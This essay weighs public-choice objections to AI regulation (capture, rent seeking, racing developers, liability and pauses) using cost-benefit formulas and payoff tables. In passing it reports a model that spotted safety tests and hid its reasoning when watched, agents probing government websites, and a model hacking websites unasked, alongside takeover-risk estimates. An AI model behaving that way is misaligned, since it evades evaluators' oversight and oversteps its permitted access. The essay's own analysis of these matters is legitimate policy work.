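# Accepting AI risk while rejecting AI regulation on public-choice grounds

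## Public choice and the ways to govern a dangerous technology

Some economists and policy writers accept that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be seriously dangerous but oppose most rules that governments might write to contain it, mainly because they doubt that governments would regulate it well. These regulation sceptics expect regulatory agencies to end up serving the companies they oversee, to know too little about the technology, to be cautious about the wrong things, or to become dangerous themselves. Safety advocates disagree and want binding measures to reduce the gravest risks.

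Those risks differ in kind. Misuse is harm from people using an AI system as a tool, such as a criminal who gets a model to attack a hospital's computers. Misalignment is harm from an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. A rule that keeps criminals from using a model does nothing about a misaligned model inside the company that built it.

The risks also differ in scale. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large damage, and existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle quotes a statement that lists reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which is one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models).

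### Public choice

The sceptics' picture of government comes largely from public choice, the economic study of politics. Its working assumption is that voters, officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests much as people in markets do. Buchanan and Tullock set out this approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), they argue that moving an activity out of the market "cannot itself change the nature of man", so people who are short-sighted as shoppers will be short-sighted as voters too. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a later text in the same tradition, gives a methodological reason for making the same assumption about both settings. An economist who assumes selfish merchants and selfless officials cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the institutions or from the assumption.

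None of this requires officials to be corrupt, but it does require an account of why some interests get their way in a democracy and others don't. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) supplied one. Economists and political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest will act together on it. Olson argued that members of a large group won't, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal, unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward for taking part. Each member gets the benefit whether or not he helped, and one member's help makes no visible difference. *Collective action* (Olson 2008) notes that in a group of ten equal members, each gets a tenth of the gain from anything he does for the group, while in a group of a million he gets a millionth.

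Suppose a rule is worth $10 million to each of five firms and costs each of 100 million people one dollar. The firms gain $50 million and the public loses $100 million, so the country as a whole is $50 million worse off. If a lobbying campaign for the rule costs $30 million, the five firms can agree to put in $6 million each, and each comes out $4 million ahead. The public could match the campaign with 30 cents a person, less than a third of what each person stands to lose. But nobody has a reason to send the 30 cents, because one contribution will not decide the matter. Most people would also spend more than a dollar's worth of time just finding out that the rule exists. The rule may well pass, even though informed voters would reject it in a referendum.

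Economists usually call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out that Olson was writing about the other side of the problem, how a lobby gets anyone to pay dues. He found supporting evidence in the size of trade associations. Of 421 in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He also limited the argument in a way its users sometimes forget. A single industry is powerful on questions that only it cares about, but business as a whole has the usual problems of a large group. Olson noted that business had failed to stop the growth of social-welfare legislation and progressive taxation.

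The $30 million that the firms spent on lobbying is also a cost. Tullock made this point in a 1967 article and recounted its history in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003). Economists of the time treated a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers, and counted only the sales prevented by the higher price as a loss to society. By that measure monopoly did little harm, and one well-known estimate put the loss for the United States at 0.07 percent of national product. Tullock asked what a firm would pay to get the monopoly. A firm that can earn $100 by spending $99 to force out its rivals will do so, and its accounts will show a profit of only one dollar. He was largely interested in this kind of spending on government protection, which Anne Krueger named rent seeking in 1974. In the example above, if the lobbying produced nothing of value, the rule leaves the country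 $80 million worse off, not $50 million.

Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, objects that lobbyists are members of society too and do not regard their fees as waste. This is a fair objection to counting the fees as waste, since they are transfers, but a lobbyist's working time is a loss to society if he could have spent it making something that people wanted.

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) applied this way of thinking to regulators. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his cases was the American system of oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. Half that sum in cash would have suited the industry equally well, but Stigler argued that it did not ask for cash because refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Above all, an established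 industry wants the state to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Stigler thought it pointless to scold such agencies or appoint better people to them, because their conduct would change only when their political support did.

Later writers have called this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator towards private interests and away from the public's. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His evidence does not fully support his thesis. The interests of farmers and railroads and the quality of the roads explained about half of the variation between states in weight limits on four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In his attempt to predict when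 states would begin to license eleven occupations, more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. Even a sympathetic reader in ProMarket thinks his most famous line overclaims.

The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule may improve health or safety and still favour large firms, because they can bear its fixed costs more easily. His examples are American drug testing and the banking rules of 2010, which drove many small banks out of business. This version is more useful for AI, because hardly anyone claims that AI safety rules would do no good.

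Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule that profits a few people can look like a moral cause. He wrote it while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because they remove legal competition on Sundays. The two groups need not meet or like each other. Politicians can accept the bootleggers' support while defending the laws on the Baptists' moral grounds.

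Yandle went into government expecting to teach regulators economics, but found that many already knew it. They wanted to make their own jobs easier and avoid mistakes, so they preferred simple uniform rules even when these were wasteful. One such rule made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a plant-wide target would have cleaned the air as much for far less money.

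R Street, a free-market policy institute, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers, though it grants that many of the advocates are undoubtedly sincere. Determining whether AI companies really behave like bootleggers requires evidence beyond the theory itself.

Proof that companies profit from a safety rule is not proof that the rule is bad, and this gap in the theory matters a great deal for AI. The rule in the example only moved money. Suppose it also lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, and that the other figures are yearly too. The expected saving is $200 million a year, or two dollars a person, so each person is now a dollar better off even though the five firms still profit from the rule. The protection is spread as thinly as the cost. If a good safety rule would cut the firms' profits, Olson's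 logic predicts that they will lobby against it and that most of the people it would protect will not lobby for it. Public choice therefore gives reasons to expect too few good rules as well as too many bad ones, though regulation sceptics tend to dwell on the bad ones.

### The instruments

Governments, courts and markets can act on a dangerous technology at several points. Approval regulation acts earliest, barring a company from releasing a product until an agency accepts the evidence for it, as with new drugs in the United States. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences. Required safeguards are looser, since the company needs no permission but must take certain precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or protecting it from theft. Both are ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before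 any harm occurs.

Disclosure rules leave decisions to the company but require it to publish information, such as its safety plan, its test results or a report on each serious accident. Customers, journalists and legislators can then draw their own conclusions. Published claims may be false, so some proposals add a private verifier, with or without a government licence, to check the company's safety practices.

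Liability works through the courts after harm has occurred, though its supporters expect the prospect of a large bill to make companies careful beforehand. Under the ordinary negligence standard, a company pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Neither standard deters much once the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. A firm worth $10 billion that might cause $1 trillion of damage has a financial reason to worry about only the first $10 billion, which lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. After extinction, there would be no court left to award damages. Some proposals therefore make companies pay for near misses, events that did limited harm but resembled ones that could have been catastrophic.

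Insurance replaces a possible future bill with a premium that the company pays now. An insurer can charge a reckless developer more or refuse to cover it. The known drawback is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

Public spending has no fixed place in this order, because a government can pay for safety research or stronger computer defences at any time. It also doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so it offers some protection against models from countries or criminals that domestic rules can't reach.

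Regulation sceptics tend to object most to the policy instruments that apply earliest. An approval agency has to predict what a new system will do, and it controls entry, the power that Stigler thought industries want most. Safety advocates want early instruments because some harms would leave no one to compensate or to learn from them. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about how many of AI's potential harms are of this kind.

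### The regulation sceptics

Six writers who will come up often disagree about how great the danger is. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, argued in 2023 against halting AI development. His colleague Robin Hanson would rather make developers pay for harm and insure against it than require them to get permission. Dean Ball worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025 and has proposed private bodies to check developers' safety practices. Adam Thierer, of R Street, is the main advocate of permissionless innovation. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* describes this policy as responding to actual problems rather than heading off theoretical ones. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology.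 Jason Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute and regards safety as part of technological progress.

Their position is easy to confuse with denial of the risk, and some arithmetic keeps the two apart. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster without some rule, *q* the probability with it, *H* the harm, and *C* everything the rule costs, including the good products that never appear. The rule is worth having if

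(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

Someone who denies the risk thinks that *p* is close to zero. A regulation sceptic can grant that *p* is uncomfortably high but argue that the rule would barely lower the probability, cost too much, or make things worse, so that *q* is larger than *p*. R Street's case against AI safety legislation, for instance, is meant to hold "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks".

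I doubt that it can hold quite so generally.

If a rule is meant to prevent a bad year for one industry, a high cost and a small reduction in probability are enough reason to reject it. The same argument is rarely enough when the harm is human extinction, because reducing the probability by one in a thousand outweighs almost any cost. A sceptic who accepts existential risk therefore has to argue that the rule would not lower the probability at all, that it would raise it, or that some other measure would lower it further.

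These writers do want some government. Yandle would like to prolong the unregulated period, but he describes it as bounded by courts, property rights and common law. Liability and public spending also require a state to provide judges and collect taxes. Public choice itself contains a case for government, since Olson's argument about large groups explains why voluntary action fails to supply law and order, defence or clean air. Protection from an AI catastrophe is the same kind of good, because it covers everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it.

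## Granting the danger while doubting the regulator

### What the writers concede

Regulation sceptics disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the case for a rule depends a good deal on which danger a writer accepts. Dean Ball has given the clearest figures. In an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence, meaning a system robustly better than people at all intellectual work, at more than 80 percent and perhaps 90 within 20 years. He thought it much less likely that a model would turn on humanity by itself, calling those odds "quite low" but not zero.

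One reason he gave is that war costs so much that a clever system seeking resources would do better by creating economic value. He said the most successful conquerors of the modern era are companies. He also expects AI to spread slowly through armies and industries, because they replace their equipment over decades. In the essay *2023*, Ball adds that many safety advocates are too vague about what a superintelligence could do and too ready to assume that it could do anything.

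Misuse worries Ball far more. When people say that the law would hold a terrorist liable for an engineered pandemic, he replies sarcastically that he looks forward to suing al-Qaeda. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he opposes nearly all AI regulation, along with pauses and bans, but supports state action against catastrophic misuse. If a criminal used an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, the company could not cover the loss, since Ball puts its worth at $800 billion. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, he concludes that markets and lawsuits often handle such risks badly and that deliberate regulation is often necessary. Safety advocates say much the same, but unlike them, Ball wants narrow rules, because he thinks an overreaction could do much more damage than an underreaction.

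Ball's view of misalignment seems to have shifted during 2026. In September he wrote on social media that experts had lost, or would soon lose, the ability to give robust assurances that frontier systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). He called for an end to the AI "race" and for international coordination. He was conceding a danger in the systems themselves, whoever uses them. He had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures in July, though he says in *That Untravell'd World* that nobody at the company approves his personal writing in advance. In an October lecture at Harvard, he attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects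 “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Tyler Cowen concedes less. In an essay on existential risk for Marginal Revolution in March 2023, he argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology this large. He regarded extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also expected the world to change drastically whether or not Americans stopped building AI, so he didn't think a halt would restore safety. His argument is a reasonable warning against false precision, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Someone who can't foresee the outcome has no grounds for calling disaster unlikely, and a whole class of outcomes can be fairly probable even if each detailed story about it is improbable. Cowen has since moved some way towards intervention. Ball quotes a recent line in which he favours "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that help somewhat with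 safety and give governments limited control.

Robin Hanson worries less than most safety advocates about "foom", an AI system improving itself explosively, but in a 2023 post, *Foom Liability*, he looked for a policy that would work whether the risk is large or small. If companies are liable for accidents, they pay little when there are none, and no official has to guess the odds in advance.

Other pro-technology writers accept the danger of misuse but reject the idea of misalignment outright. Two of them, writing in Breakthrough Journal, say that governments must account for real risks from AI but call the concept of misalignment incoherent. They complain that people apply the word both to a model that obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website unasked to solve a problem. They add that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or testing,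 not commercial products with reasonable safeguards. Their complaint about the word is partly fair, but a model that hacks websites unasked is dangerous whatever we call its behavior. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) warns of misuse by governments, through mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and proposes training models to respect liberty.

These positions lead to different rules. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* recommends asking where a risk arises before choosing a remedy. Misuse begins when an outsider gets hold of a capable model, so a rule can control who has access and what the released model will refuse to do. The police can help too, because the state can find and punish the misuser. A rule against misalignment has to cover training and internal use. Someone who accepts only the risk of misuse therefore has little reason to support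 a halt to training. Rob Wiblin told Ball in an interview that how plausible someone finds loss of control is probably the best single predictor of their views on AI governance.

### Comparing real regulators with real markets

Even if AI is dangerous and companies will do too little about it, which economists call a market failure, it doesn't follow that a government should step in. The economist Harold Demsetz explained why in 1969. He accused his colleagues of a "nirvana approach", in which they compared an actual, imperfect market with an ideal alternative and then recommended the ideal. He thought they should compare arrangements that could really exist. A real regulator faces lobbying and has limited knowledge, so a critic of the market has to show that this regulator would do better than the companies it oversees.

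The comparison fits in one line of algebra. The earlier test for a rule set the chance of disaster with the rule against the chance without it, and it helps to split the rule's effect in two. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe with no rule, *e* the fraction of that chance that the regulator removes, and *s* the chance of catastrophe that the rule itself adds. With the rule in force the chance is *p*(1 − *e*) + *s*, so the rule lowers it by *pe* − *s*. If *L* is the loss from a catastrophe and *C* is the value of the benefits that people forgo because of the rule, a government should regulate only if

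(*p* × *e* − *s*) × *L* > *C*.

A rule can add danger if it slows the careful companies and lets careless ones take the lead, helps a government monopolise the technology, or drives development out of sight. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical student account of the October lecture, Ball prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he fears an outcome like that of the war on drugs, with dangerous systems "driven underground".

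Some invented figures show how the parts interact. Let *L* be $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year.

| Chance with no rule (*p*) | Fraction removed (*e*) | Chance added (*s*) | Net reduction | Most the rule is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | $100 billion |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | $900 billion |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | none | nothing |

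Raising *p* from 2 to 10 percent, a fivefold increase, makes the rule nine times as valuable because the danger that the rule adds stays the same. At a *p* of 2 percent, a regulator who removes a tenth of the danger and adds a danger of one in 500 does not change the total risk. A rule reduces the risk only if *p* is larger than *s* divided by *e*, which is 1 percent in the first two rows.

That threshold doesn't depend on the loss *L*, and if the rule raises the risk, a larger loss makes the rule worse. Safety advocates therefore can't answer Demsetz by pointing to the stakes alone. Regulation sceptics who accept a risk of extinction, and so can't rely on cost, have to argue that *s* is at least as large as *pe*. No one has a record of AI catastrophes under different rules from which to estimate *e* or *s*, and most of the sceptics' evidence about regulators comes from airlines, oil and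 medicines.

Demsetz's principle also applies to the alternative that sceptics favour, since a market that stays unregulated may be an ideal too. Ball expects the national-security agencies to seek control once they see what frontier models can do, so the real alternative to a modest rule now may be a harsh one after the first scare.

Paul Christiano's estimates would put the risk well above the threshold. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, he said that if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes at length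 an interview from that month in which he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1. If *p* is 50 percent, even a regulator who removes only a tenth of the danger lowers it by five percentage points, and the rule would have to add more than that to do net harm.

Christiano admits that he has no quantitative model or comparable past events behind these numbers. His account also gives the sceptics some support, because he expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, so he doesn't expect *e* to be close to one. He also thinks that present methods of risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. That is a good reason for alarm, but officials who can't detect a problem won't remove much of the risk.

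### The race between companies

Regulation sceptics expect companies to take some care without a rule, because a company that causes a disaster loses its customers and perhaps everything it owns, and its executives' own families could be harmed. Safety advocates reply that competition stops companies from acting on their interest in avoiding disaster, even when they all recognise it.

In an example with invented figures, two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion. Each can develop its models carefully or fast. If they make the same choice, they split the market, and if only one goes fast, it takes $80 billion. One company going fast creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and if both go fast, the chance is 12 percent. Because the companies are alike, A's expected payoffs are enough to describe the game.

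| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of catastrophe | A's payoff in money ($ billion) | A's payoff if a catastrophe also costs it $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | Careful | 10% | 72 | 42 |
| Careful | Fast | 10% | 18 | −12 |
| Fast | Fast | 12% | 44 | 8 |

If A counts only money, it should go fast whatever B does. Going fast earns it $72 billion instead of $50 billion if B is careful, and $44 billion instead of $18 billion if B goes fast. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and earn $44 billion each, when they could have earned $50 billion each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone outside the two companies faces a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $12 trillion if a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A imposes this risk to gain $22 billion or $26 billion, depending on what B does. Public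 choice theory predicts this failure as readily as it predicts the capture of regulatory agencies.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks this picture can make the problem look harder than it is. He points out that when a catastrophe is bad enough for the players themselves, each may want to be careful as long as the other is. The last column of the table shows such a case. If A's owners also count a catastrophe as a $300 billion loss to themselves, perhaps because they value their lives, A does better by being careful when B is careful (50 against 42) and by going fast when B goes fast (8 against −12). It is now stable for both companies to be careful or for both to go fast, and they need trust to reach the first outcome, which is better. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

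In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, a country expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it wins the race to superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival wins, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If it expects its rival to rush, it has a strong reason to rush too, since winning would mean a lower risk and a better world order if people survive. If it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk. Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will rush may bring about the race it fears.

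How much government the problem requires depends partly on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to punish companies that defect. In a stag hunt, the companies may only need proof that their rivals are being careful, which private inspectors could perhaps supply. A sceptic can therefore accept that companies are racing and still prefer something lighter than regulation. But this works only if the players believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless and won't want an agreement.

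The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint that models an AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The result depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. That last outcome goes away when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips shrinks. A larger prize for the winner makes an agreement harder to reach, and Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

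All of this supports the claim that *p* is high in an unregulated market, but it doesn't show how a regulator would respond to the race. Carlsmith goes further, arguing that one of the state's basic functions is to help people coordinate when they won't do it by themselves. He thinks a company that takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A neutral third party would have to certify that the company met clear standards, and proceeding without certification would be illegal. He concedes that people reasonably bring their general views of regulation to AI but thinks the stakes make it an unusual case. The stakes justify accepting more burdensome regulation, but they don't make a regulator competent.

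Carlsmith's figures can also show how a national rule might add danger. Suppose that the leading country is sure to finish first, with a 50 percent risk of extinction, and that a domestic rule would cut this to 40. If the delay gives the rival, whose risk is 60 percent, a chance *r* of finishing first, the overall risk becomes 40 + 20*r* percent. At a one-in-four chance of losing the lead, the risk is 45 percent and the rule has lost half its benefit. At one in two it has lost all of it, and above that it increases the risk. Carlsmith recognises the problem, and is more optimistic about restraint within a country than between countries, though fairly pessimistic about both.

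### Dropped pledges and voluntary pauses

The developers' behaviour offers some evidence about whether they are in such a race. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, amending its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The money column of the table would lead one to expect both clauses, because a company that planned to be careful whatever its rivals did would not need them.

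Developers and their staff have also asked for help slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which attributes the problem to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported a similar appeal from OpenAI in September.

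Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, while Trump and the Chinese government rejected the idea. In a follow-up essay, which thezvi reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei named five elements as the minimum for effective legislation.

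A company that wanted to be careful and could do so without falling behind its competitors would not need to ask for regulation, so such requests are some evidence of a race. But companies can also profit from the rules they ask for. Their dropped pledges are stronger evidence, because dropping a pledge at least hurts a company's reputation.

There is some historical support for the idea that competition makes companies less cautious. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing hid the plane's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. But the example is awkward for safety advocates because Boeing was working under one of the world's most demanding approval regimes. The case is therefore evidence of the limits of regulators as well as of self-regulation.

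OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence that it does not always put speed first. When it found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, though no law required it to. Anthropic was its main rival at the frontier, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI slowed down only because it had a comfortable lead. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again after its agents probed government websites, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next model over safety concerns.

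The pauses were short, though, and the first ended in a release that Rodriguez finds troubling. By her account, Astra recognised around half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. She expects longer pauses to become harder as AI takes over more of the research, because a rival with thousands of automated researchers could make several months of progress while OpenAI paused for one.

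Judging by this record, the developers fall somewhere between the two payoff columns. They will give up some revenue when an event makes the danger vivid, as the attack on Hugging Face did that summer, but they won't promise to keep doing so if a rival doesn't. In the formula, *p* should be the chance of catastrophe given this much voluntary caution, so that a pause the company would have made anyway isn't counted as a benefit of a rule.

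Sceptics could also point to how few people would need to agree. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down, but that company heads want only steps that don't require them to act alone. By Olson's logic, a group that small should find it fairly easy to organise. American antitrust law may be part of the obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei has asked for a waiver so that companies can agree on limits. A waiver would use the state to permit coordination rather than to direct the companies' work, but it would do nothing about a developer that refuses to join.

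### Mistakes that nobody can learn from

Permissionless innovation, the policy that Adam Thierer favours, depends on learning from mistakes. Companies release products, and when something goes wrong, courts, customers and engineers correct it. This method has worked for most technologies, and nobody has to guess in advance which dangers are real. It also tends to lower *p* over time without any rule.

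Safety advocates object that it works only if there are survivors. Christiano told reporters that recent incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, had done only small-scale harm, but similar behaviour in very powerful systems might cause "irreversible harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. The two writers in Breakthrough Journal take a calmer view of the same events. They compare tests of frontier models to test flights that push a new aircraft to extremes so engineers can find out where it fails.

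The comparison works while a failure stays small and the next model resembles the last one. How long that will be true is an empirical question. Christiano thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that developers will build a superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. If that happened, a lesson from this summer's models might arrive too late or no longer apply. Ball expects new technology to take decades to spread through armies and industries, which would leave much more time to learn. On this point, the sceptics' case for waiting depends on the speed of AI progress at least as much as on the quality of regulators.

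Ball also argues from irreversibility. He told 80,000 Hours that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early choices shape later ones, and that a wrong early choice could lock society into the outcome it was meant to avoid. This is a serious concern when a law builds an industry around itself. But unlike extinction, a bad law can be reversed, though with difficulty. The two are equally irreversible only if the law itself makes a permanent catastrophe more likely, for example by helping a government take lasting control. Ball does worry about this, and *These Parchment Barriers* describes concentrated power as the largest long-run risk.

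Carlsmith's answer is to prepare for restraint without imposing it yet, which he calls "building the brakes". A government would develop the means to slow AI down and use them if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Companies could carry on in the meantime, so few benefits would be lost until the government used the brakes. The means could still be abused, so *s* would not be zero, and the preparation would be wasted if the warning came too late.

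### A pause as a simple rule

Some supporters of a pause accept most of what the sceptics say about officials. They argue that a pause would require much less of a government than detailed safety rules would, because officials don't need to understand how each model works to stop the training of larger ones.

Rodriguez compares two kinds of rule. Under checkpoints, a company could keep building until its model reached a dangerous ability, and would then have to prove that it could control the model before going further. An independent body would have to decide which abilities are dangerous and what counts as proof, although models already recognise many of the tests. A speed limit would instead cap the computing power a company may use to train a single model and raise the cap slowly, or not at all in the case of a pause. An inspector would mostly have to count chips and measure how long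 they run.

A single cap for all companies also gives them less to lobby for, because an agency that judges each model on its merits has more chances to favour particular companies. Each exemption would reduce that benefit, and there would be pressure to grant many.

But enforcement may need a good deal of competence. Engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware, and Rodriguez cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model rivalled the best American ones in early 2025 with reportedly far less computing power. The New Indian Express notes that satellites could count the missiles capped by arms treaties, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering routine questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Officials would also have to keep finished models safe.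 Christiano fears that if a company held back a very powerful system, thieves might take it, and the company would then be racing against them.

Carlsmith points out that people want a pause largely to give safety research time to catch up, but some of that research needs work on advanced models. If officials ban everything, they stop much of the research the pause was meant to allow, and if they allow exceptions, they are back to judging individual projects. Someone also has to decide when the pause ends, which means judging later whether a model is safe. He also worries that international restraint would concentrate power over AI or hand ground to authoritarian governments.

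How much people would lose from a pause depends on what it stops. Rodriguez notes that people could keep using the models they already have and that businesses have barely begun to exploit them, so the loss would be the value of better models for as long as the pause lasted. That loss could still be large, particularly if those models would cure diseases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has published a plan for slowing down, argues that restraint need not mean stagnation. Under his plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). But if growth that fast is possible under restraint, people may also be giving up an enormous amount of growth.

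The formula can be used to compare a pause with detailed rules. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a one-year pause would halve the danger, add 0.5 percentage points of risk through theft and secret projects, and cost $1 trillion in benefits. Suppose that detailed rules would cut the danger by a tenth, add 0.1 percentage points of risk, and cost $100 billion in benefits. The loss from a catastrophe is still $100 trillion.

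| Chance with no rule (*p*) | Net value of detailed rules | Net value of a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$100 billion | −$1 trillion |
| 2% | zero | −$500 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $3.5 trillion |

The pause is worth having only if *p* is above 3 percent, and just above that point it also becomes better than the detailed rules. Its simplicity would improve its score by raising *e*, if officials can enforce a pause more easily than they can judge safety tests, but would not reduce the cost. With these figures, Christiano's estimate for the next year would justify a pause, and anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent should reject both policies, even if the two agreed completely about how well governments work.

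## Whether AI rules would protect the firms they bind

The calculations so far use fixed numbers for a regulator's effectiveness and the cost of its rules. Regulatory capture would change both, and it comes in two forms. In protective capture, which Stigler described, established companies obtain rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. In corrosive capture, a term from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, companies weaken, delay or kill a rule that would have bound them.

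Protective capture mostly raises *C*, the cost of the rule, because customers lose the cheaper or better products that rivals would have sold. Corrosive capture mostly lowers *e*, the fraction of the danger that the rule removes. If lobbying halves *e* for the invented rule in the earlier example, the most that rule is worth falls from $900 billion to $400 billion when the risk is 10 percent, and from $100 billion to nothing when the risk is 2 percent. A sceptic who thinks the danger is large therefore needs a stronger argument against the rule than a prediction that the industry will weaken it.

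### How an agency comes to depend on the industry

R Street Institute attributes regulatory capture in AI to an imbalance of knowledge. Models are so complex that legislators have to ask the companies how they work, and a company that helps define which developers a law covers can shift the cost onto others. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites Adam Thierer's observation that established AI companies often write their own regulation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists gaps in expertise, staff movement and the power to set the agenda as ordinary routes to capture.

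In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of industry influence in the United States, a former congressional staffer described a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who worked on cybercrime. At a congressional hearing, the former officials mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. The legislators needed the information and could not easily separate the two. Companies also help to pay for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer thought that extra expertise makes the most extreme regulation less likely, which could be because the technical staff favour the industry or because they recognise bad ideas.

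Compliance costs can hurt small developers more than large ones. A rule that cost every developer $10 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork would take 0.05 percent of revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20 percent from one with $50 million. If both normally had a 15 percent profit margin, the large company would lose about 0.3 percent of its profit, while the small one would go from earning $7.5 million to losing $2.5 million.

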